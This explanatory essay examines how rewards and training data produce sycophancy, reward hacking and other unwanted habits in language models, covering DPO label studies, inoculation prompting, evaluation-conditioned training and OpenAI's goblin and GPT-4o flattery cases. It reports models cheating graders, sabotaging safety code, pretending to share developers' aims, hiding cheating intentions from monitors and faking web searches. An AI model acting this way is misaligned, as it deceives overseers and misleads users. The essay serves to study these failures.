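In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in one of the same models, OLMo 3 7B. They asked it 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research proved it wrong. The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.

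Someone who read the preference data would conclude that it discouraged sycophancy. Only 11 of about 260,000 comparisons involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the preferred answer never accepted a false correction. When exactly one of two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time.

The cause was that, in nearly half the comparisons, a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written the preferred answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, the rejected answer. The large model abandoned correct answers under pressure 22.5 times as often as the small one. The developers of OLMo 3 used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the policy more likely to write whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones. The labels fitted two explanations equally well, that the preferred answers were better and that they were more like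 Qwen3-32B's, and becoming more like Qwen3-32B included giving way under pressure.

Blank and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping the labels so that the small model's answers were marked as preferred. A model trained on these comparisons alone gave way 35% of the time with the original labels and 0.6% of the time with the swapped ones. Across 15 pairs of source models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave way. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious comparisons made little difference, so the signal was probably spread thinly across the whole dataset.

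*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the disagreement between these studies to the use of "sycophancy" for two different behaviours. The researchers tested 13 saved copies of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Every pretrained model already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. When the user simply objected after the model had answered, the pretrained models they could test mostly kept their answers, while all the models post-trained from them changed their answers more often.

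Counting changed answers can also hide how much a suggestion influences a model. Yao and colleagues measure the model's *lead*, the logarithm of how many times more likely its own answer is than the suggested one, and the *push*, the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. A push of 1.5 changes the answer when the lead is 1, but a push twice as large doesn't when the lead is 5. Post-training made the typical lead 2 to 20 times larger, so models could appear more independent even if the user's opinion influenced them no less.

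The models mostly lost that firmness in conversation. When "I think the answer is X" came before the question, post-trained models switched to X on 12–52% of the questions they would otherwise have got right. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they switched on 61–100%. Tülu 3 models gave way most after supervised fine-tuning and less after DPO, while OLMo 2 models gave way more after each stage of training. The swapped labels show that preference training can create this habit, but the Tülu 3 results show that it doesn't always do so.

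Rewards from automated evaluators can also be ambiguous. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers then trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on instructions that emphasised each quality and another copy on instructions that emphasised its opposite. Emphasising the quality produced more unwarranted agreement than emphasising its opposite in all 20 cases, with averages of 39.9% and 36.9%, and the difference grew throughout training. The effect is modest, given that the researchers had picked qualities likely to show it. For 20 qualities chosen at random, the difference was positive for some and negative for others.

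### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A reward for the final answer also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to arrive there. Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and succeed 95% of the time, while the other half use unsound reasoning and succeed 30% of the time. Overall, 62.5% of attempts succeed, and unsound reasoning produced

0.15 / 0.625 = 24%

of the successes. Reinforcement learning still discourages unsound reasoning on average, because it earns 0.30 against an overall average of 0.625. But developers often keep a model's successful attempts and train another model to imitate them. Nothing then counts against the unsound attempts, and 24% of the examples teach faulty reasoning.

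Rewarding each step can close this gap. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding steps with rewarding final answers on school mathematics problems. Rewarding final answers produced about as many correct answers and took much less labelling. But getting sound reasoning as well required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. Their best system used faulty reasoning in 3.4% of the solutions that reached the correct answer, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier result. These models were far weaker than today's, so the rates may no longer hold.

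They trained one of their reward models only to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer, yet its scores agreed better with people's judgements of individual steps than with the labels it was trained on. Checking the steps was presumably an easier way to predict success than working out the answer independently. A model can therefore learn what its trainers intended from an ambiguous reward when that is the easiest thing to learn.

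Rewards for outcomes also encourage guessing. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that if only success earns a reward, even an attempt that will probably fail is always better than a safe fallback such as stopping. If success earns 1, an attempt with a 5% chance of success earns 0.05 on average, while stopping earns 0. If stopping earned 0.3, the model would do better to attempt only tasks where its chance of success was above 30%. In practice, simply adding such a reward made training brittle, but Arora and colleagues still trained models that largely kept their abilities and chose the fallback when an attempt would be unreliable.

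Step rewards don't remove the ambiguity altogether, because someone has to judge the steps, and a step can look sound without being so.

### Random rewards that raised scores

In 2025 Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that training sometimes improves a language model a great deal even when the rewards have no connection to its answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Other families of models, including Llama and OLMo, gained little or nothing from random rewards.

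After training, the model worked through more than 90% of the problems by writing out computer code, which it could not run, up from 65% before training. Its answers were more often right when it wrote code, so anything that made it do so more often raised the score.

It is less obvious why random rewards should favour any style, because under GRPO, the training algorithm used, they give every answer an average credit of zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a safety limit that stops a single update from changing a token's probability by more than about 20%. A token with a probability of 2% reaches the limit at 2.4%, but a token at 85% would reach it only at 102%, which is impossible. The limit therefore holds back increases for unlikely tokens but not for likely ones, and over many updates the model does more of what it already tended to do. When the researchers removed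 the effect of clipping, random rewards no longer helped reliably.

Other researchers questioned whether the model had learned any mathematics. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed more than half of the problems word for word, probably because it had seen them in pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards brought steady improvement. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that several such papers had also exaggerated the gains by underestimating the models' scores before training on rewards.

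These explanations are compatible, because random rewards may have amplified a style that helped the model recall answers it had memorised. All the explanations attribute the gain to what was in the model before training, so a higher score after reinforcement learning is not by itself evidence that the model learned what the reward was supposed to teach.

### A few bad examples before the reward

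Earlier training can also determine whether a model learns reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built arithmetic puzzles in which a model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by cheating. They could check every solution exactly, but the training reward did not depend on that check.

When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly, only two of eight models learned to cheat, and the others got better at the puzzles. The researchers next trained the models that had not cheated to imitate 15,599 successful attempts by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of those attempts, fewer than 200, had succeeded by cheating. When they then repeated the reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96% of its attempts, and Qwen3-8B cheated about as often. Llama 3.1 8B still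 hardly ever cheated.

The reward was identical in both cases, and cheating always earned as much as solving the puzzle. But most models had to see examples of cheating before they tried it often enough for the reward to strengthen it. The 1.2% were in the training data because the researchers had followed the common practice of keeping every rewarded attempt. When they removed the cheating attempts before training, cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

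The cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, 3% of Qwen2.5-7B's apparently successful solutions were cheats before any of this training, and 38% were afterwards. The model cheated in a different way there, so it had learned something more general than one trick.

An Anthropic study from November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that reward hacking can lead to much broader misbehaviour. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that the company had used for real models and knew to be vulnerable. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When they asked it to work on the code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, although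 no reward had ever encouraged sabotage.

### How the prompt changes the lesson

In the same study, telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable on these tasks reduced the broader misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. The researchers' explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking the rules learns to be the kind of model that breaks rules. If the prompt permits the cheating, rewarding it no longer supports that broader lesson.

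This technique is called inoculation prompting. Two papers introduced it in October 2025, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and one by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues. In Tan and colleagues' simplest demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learns both habits. If every training prompt includes the sentence "You always speak in Spanish", and the developers leave it out after training, the model writes in English but still in capitals. The sentence accounts for the Spanish, so the model doesn't need to change its general behaviour to produce Spanish answers during training.

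A simple calculation supports this account for training by imitation. The pressure to make an answer more likely is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already gives it. If a prompt raises the probability of answering in Spanish from 5% to 90%, 1 − P falls from 0.95 to 0.1. Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that best elicit the unwanted behaviour before training also best prevent the model from learning it, as one would expect from this calculation.

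When Khalifa and colleagues tried inoculation on their puzzles, the model nearly stopped cheating once they removed the instruction, but it solved fewer puzzles early in training and only partly recovered. Removing the bad examples beforehand and penalising detected cheating both worked better. However, both require a way to recognise cheating, whereas inoculation requires only that developers can name the behaviour in advance.

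### Telling the model how reliable its evaluator is

Developers can also use the prompt to describe the evaluator. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) label each training example with a description of its evaluator, including the evaluator's flaws. When people use the model after training, the label describes an ideal evaluator that never appeared in training. They hope the model will associate the bad behaviour it learned with the flawed evaluators, and so not show it under the new label.

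In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Half the users' answers were wrong. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, s, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5.

| The user's answer is | Reward if the model says "correct" | Reward if the model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

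When the user is wrong, honesty is rewarded more than agreement if s is below 1, and less if s is above 1. Because s averages exactly 1, a model that cannot tell which evaluator it faces gets the same average reward for correcting a wrong answer as for endorsing it, so the reward gives it no reason to change. The label removes this tie by expressing s as a percentage of its maximum, so honesty is rewarded more below 67% and agreement is rewarded more above it.

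The researchers trained one group of models with correct labels, one with no labels and one with shuffled labels. The shuffled group was a control. Its prompts looked the same, but the percentages had no connection to the actual reward. If extra text about suggestibility were enough to make a model more careful, this group would improve too.

| Training | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
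| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The test used a suggestibility label of 0%, while the labels in training ranged only from 33% to 100%. False agreement fell by more than half with correct labels and did not change with shuffled ones, so the benefit came from the link between label and reward.

The untrained model's two figures add up to 100%, which suggests that false agreement is a share of all answers. If so, the untrained model endorsed about 95% of the wrong answers. Of the nine runs averaged for correct labels, six learned to use the label and three kept the model's original tendency to agree. If those three stayed near 48%, the other six must have averaged between 8% and 9%. The test was also not entirely independent of training, because the researchers chose which saved copies to keep partly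 by how the models behaved at a label of 17%, well below the training range.

A second experiment used imitation instead of rewards. Harris and colleagues trained a model on political answers with a progressive or conservative slant, each labelled with the slant of the evaluator it was meant to please. They then tested it on 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposite sides, using a label for unbiased answers. The model treated the two sides evenly in 64.8% of pairs, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels.

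The model that had never seen the slanted data scored 82.0%, so correct labels recovered a little under half of the loss caused by training on that data. That model also refused to answer more often, in 8.7% of cases against 0.5%. Leaving out the slanted data would have been better for even-handedness, but the method is meant for developers who have no better feedback to use. The grader was a language model closely related to the one that wrote the training answers, and the researchers treat the results as indicating only the direction of the effect.

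### Inference about the evaluator or learned association

A model may behave differently under different evaluators because it infers what each one would reward. It may instead have learned during training to give certain responses to certain cues, without representing an evaluator. These two explanations are hard to tell apart when every test cue resembles one that training paired with a reward.

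The addition experiment has this weakness because a model following the rule "be honest when the number is low" would produce all of its results, including the good behaviour at 0%, which lies further along the same scale. Replacing the percentages with arbitrary code words, or reversing their meaning and explaining the reversal only in the test prompt, would help show whether the models use the meaning of "suggestibility".

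In the political experiment, the untrained model could already follow a request to be unbiased. The labels may have worked in the same way as inoculation, by accounting for the slant during training so that the model lost less of this ability. That requires the model to understand the label but not to reason about who wrote it. The experiment may therefore demand no more than this, even though "unbiased" was a new description and not a point on a scale.

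Association is clearly the better explanation for the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues traced to Qwen3-32B. No evaluator had rewarded giving way under pressure, so a model that correctly inferred what the evaluator wanted would not have learned to do so. Random rewards also offered nothing to infer. The cheating that spread from puzzles to programming is harder to classify. The method of cheating changed, so a narrow habit would not explain it. A general tendency to take shortcuts and a belief about what graders check would explain it equally well.

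Testing for inference requires changing what a model believes about its evaluator without rewarding it for acting on the new belief. Højmark and colleagues used invented documents to change o3's beliefs about its grader, and its behaviour changed greatly with those beliefs. The documents came with no rewards, so an association between cue and reward could not have produced the difference. The experiment covered only one model.

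A model that reasons about its evaluator may not believe the label, an objection Harris and colleagues raise to their own method. A capable model might use the label only as a clue to which of the evaluators it has met is judging it, and discount a description of an ideal evaluator as implausible. Harris and colleagues expect models to take such labels at face value to some extent, but say they are unsure. Their experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that gave short answers to single prompts, so the results do not test how a model that had learned to look for its real grader would respond to the label.

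What models write before they answer provides some evidence. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that some models discussed whether they were being tested and what the test would reward, and were sometimes wrong. But in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning that intention. So a model may take its grader into account even if it never mentions the grader.

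## Two cases from deployed chatbots

In the laboratory, researchers choose a reward and then see what a model learns from it, but a company that notices an odd habit in a deployed chatbot has to work backwards from it through all the rewards and data used in training. OpenAI has published accounts of two such searches. It traced excessive mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers to a reward for playful writing and, on considerably weaker evidence, linked a period of flattery to a reward for pleasing users.

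### Goblins

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time. Their timing could not identify a cause, because a new model differs from the old one in too many ways.

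The numbers rose again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, when some users complained of meeting the word in "almost every conversation", as Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports. This time OpenAI looked at who was getting the goblins. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and those who chose "Nerdy" got a model with standing instructions to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Compared with the average response,

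Nerdy responses: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7 times as many mentions

all other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.34 times as many mentions

so a Nerdy response contained about 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78 times as many goblins as a response elsewhere. OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly, which is fair. But this is still only a correlation, and it doesn't point to a reward. The instructions asked for playful language, and people who pick a nerdy chatbot may talk about fantasy games more than other people do.

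OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving the outputs with those words higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets.

Differences between users or topics can't explain this result, because the task was the same on both sides. Chance is also a poor explanation. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them positive. If each dataset were equally likely to be positive or negative, 16 or more would be positive about 1.3% of the time. Someone who searched through 50 unrelated rewards would then have roughly an even chance of finding one that did as well. But the reward that stood out here belonged to the same personality that had already stood out in the usage figures, which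 would be quite a coincidence. With more than 21 datasets, chance would be even less likely to explain the result.

The comparison doesn't show what in the text earned the higher score. Outputs with goblins were probably more playful in other ways, and OpenAI does not report an audit that changed only the creature words. This hardly matters for explaining the habit, since training would make goblins more common even if they only accompanied the playful tone that raised the score. It matters more for the remedy, because a reward for playfulness could go on to promote some other stock joke.

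### How the goblins got out

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in answers given without them. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without those instructions. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions rose from 2 in 100 answers to 6 in 100 with the instructions, they would have risen from roughly 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000 without them.

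We would expect this if the reward had changed something in the network that both conditions share. Adding the same amount to the log-probability of a rare word multiplies its frequency by the same factor in every context. But another reward, or a new batch of examples, could also have raised both rates. OpenAI writes that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training, which is about as much as two curves rising together can support. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* was less careful and called the Nerdy training "the culprit". The direct test would be to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and see whether the goblins still appeared. OpenAI does not report having done this.

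Reused training data may have spread the habit further. The loop that OpenAI describes works like this:

1. Training rewards playful answers, and some of them mention goblins.
2. The model starts to write more answers with goblins in them.
3. Developers take some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. The model that learns from these examples produces goblins even more readily.

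A model can learn to use the word by imitating examples, without being rewarded for it. If an example reaches the fine-tuning data without its Nerdy instructions, the model learns from it to write that way by default. This may not take many examples, as with the cheating in Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles.

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. So many examples were available to the loop, though finding them doesn't tell us how much of the habit came from this data.

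OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out data with creature words, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. By then the habit was in the network's parameters and no longer depended on the Nerdy instructions. As a stopgap, OpenAI added a line to the standing instructions in Codex, which The Decoder quotes: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

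None of this explains where the first goblins came from, because a reward can strengthen only what a model already writes. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. In an online discussion, *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, one commenter pointed out that engineers have long talked about "gremlins in the machine" because the phrase conveys a lot of hidden complexity in one word. That would explain why the model already had such metaphors, and it is consistent with OpenAI's account of why they became more common.

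### Flattery

The other case is a year older. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon complained that it praised everything. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) mentions a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". More seriously, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

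OpenAI published two post-mortems within days. The programmer Simon Willison found the first "relatively thin" and was much happier with the second. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and said it already used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to teach its models. In the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it wrote that the update had introduced "an additional reward signal" from the thumbs data. Both statements can be true if OpenAI had earlier used the thumbs in some other way, but it doesn't explain the difference.

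A user may reward an answer with a thumbs-up because it was useful or simply because they enjoyed it. OpenAI believed that a separate, primary reward had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that the changes in the update had together weakened its influence. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

A small invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and two new rewards each score the flattering answer 2 points above the frank one. Each new reward gets 20% of the total weight, at the expense of the primary one. The frank answer's lead is then

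with one new reward: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = +0.4

with both: 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2

Frankness wins when developers test either change alone but loses when they combine the two. For the real update, OpenAI names only one new reward, the thumbs signal. The other changes included fresher data and better use of memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

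### Why the tests passed

OpenAI also tested the combined model before release. The model generally did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to launch it measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users who got the new version preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day.

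These tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which were much the same as what the new reward had trained the model to produce. A model that had learned to please people instead of helping them would score well on both the tests and the reward. Held-out comparisons fail to expose a bad reward model for the same reason.

The people who talked to the model at length were less happy. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it.

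In its second post-mortem, OpenAI was tentative about the cause, offering an "early assessment" that each change "may have played a part", with user feedback "likely amplifying" the shift. Other accounts are firmer. In a public question session covered in VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), Joanne Jang, then the company's head of model behaviour, acknowledged that it was a mistake to give short-term feedback too much weight. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who with their colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, write that the company's teams "discovered the culprit" in the heavy weight on exchanges that users had liked.

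None of these accounts describes an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal. The signal is a plausible cause, because laboratory studies have found that raters often favour agreement. But sycophancy can also come from supervised fine-tuning, as in the open models that Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested, so a model becoming more flattering isn't enough to show that a reward was the cause.

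### What the fixes tested

OpenAI intervened in both cases, mainly to stop the behaviour. The fixes therefore make rather poor experiments.

| What OpenAI changed | Result | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Retired the Nerdy personality while GPT-5.4 was in use | Fewer goblins | Whether the reward had created the habit, since the network stayed the same |
| Removed the Nerdy reward and filtered the data for later training | No figures given | How much each of the two changes helps |
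| Gave GPT-4o new standing instructions | Much less harm, according to OpenAI | What in training had caused the flattery |
| Replaced the April GPT-4o with the March version | More balanced answers | Which part of the update was responsible |

Restoring the March version is the best of the four interventions because it reversed the update and the behaviour improved, which is good evidence that something in the update made the flattery worse. That isn't enough to identify the thumbs signal as the cause, because the restoration also removed the update's other changes. Testing every combination of just three changes would take eight training runs.

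OpenAI may have had an easier option. Its engineers had trained many versions of the April model in slightly different ways, so they could have measured flattery in each and compared the versions trained with and without the thumbs reward. The second post-mortem doesn't include such a comparison.

The March version was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company rolled back only as far as the March version because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A reward that OpenAI added in April can't have caused flattery that was already there in March, so at most it made an existing tendency worse.

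In the goblin case, the matched comparison makes it very likely that the Nerdy reward increased creature words under the Nerdy instructions. The reward probably also caused the rise elsewhere, but this is less certain. In the GPT-4o case, the thumbs reward is a plausible cause, but it was one of several changes whose effects OpenAI never publicly separated.

### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can count how often a chatbot mentions goblins, but they can't see the scores that OpenAI's rewards gave during training. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post from just before OpenAI published its explanation, shows how much they could work out without those scores. The operators of LMArena confirmed the rise in goblins from their own traffic, which carried no instruction against them. The blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a few raters had loved goblins and that training had exaggerated their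 feedback, which was close to OpenAI's explanation.

The post's experiment led its author towards the wrong explanation. The author asked GPT-5.5 ten times for a creature beginning with G and got "giraffe" every time. Ten replies about fantasy and adventure also contained no goblins. The author took results like these as evidence against human feedback as the source and leaned towards something that coding personas bring out. But finding no goblins in ten answers is compatible with a true rate as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, and a request for a single word leaves no room for a playful metaphor.

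Outsiders also can't rerun the training, inspect the fine-tuning data or find out which other rewards OpenAI examined and ruled out. They have to trust the company's choice of figures and cases. Both cases involved behaviour that users noticed and mocked. A reward that made answers slightly less careful would not produce an odd word that someone could search for. In a comment quoted by VentureBeat, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a similar point about GPT-4o, attributing the fuss to the model being "really, really bad at being a sycophant".

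The two cases are good evidence that a reward can go wrong in this way in a product with hundreds of millions of users. They don't show how often it happens, or how often a company looks for the responsible reward and fails to find it. The forum user Jayjader quotes OpenAI on another case in which the company found the cause. A training bug rewarded superficial use of web tools, and GPT-5.1 learned to use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched.

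In September 2026 OpenAI adopted a framework for publishing misalignment reports sooner, whether or not it has "fully explained or mitigated" the behaviour. *Be Transparent Only If Asked* (Pearl, 2026) describes the first six incidents, including a model that invented a citation and one that left later instances of itself instructions to lie. Such reports could eventually show how many cases OpenAI can't explain, although the company still decides which ones to publish.
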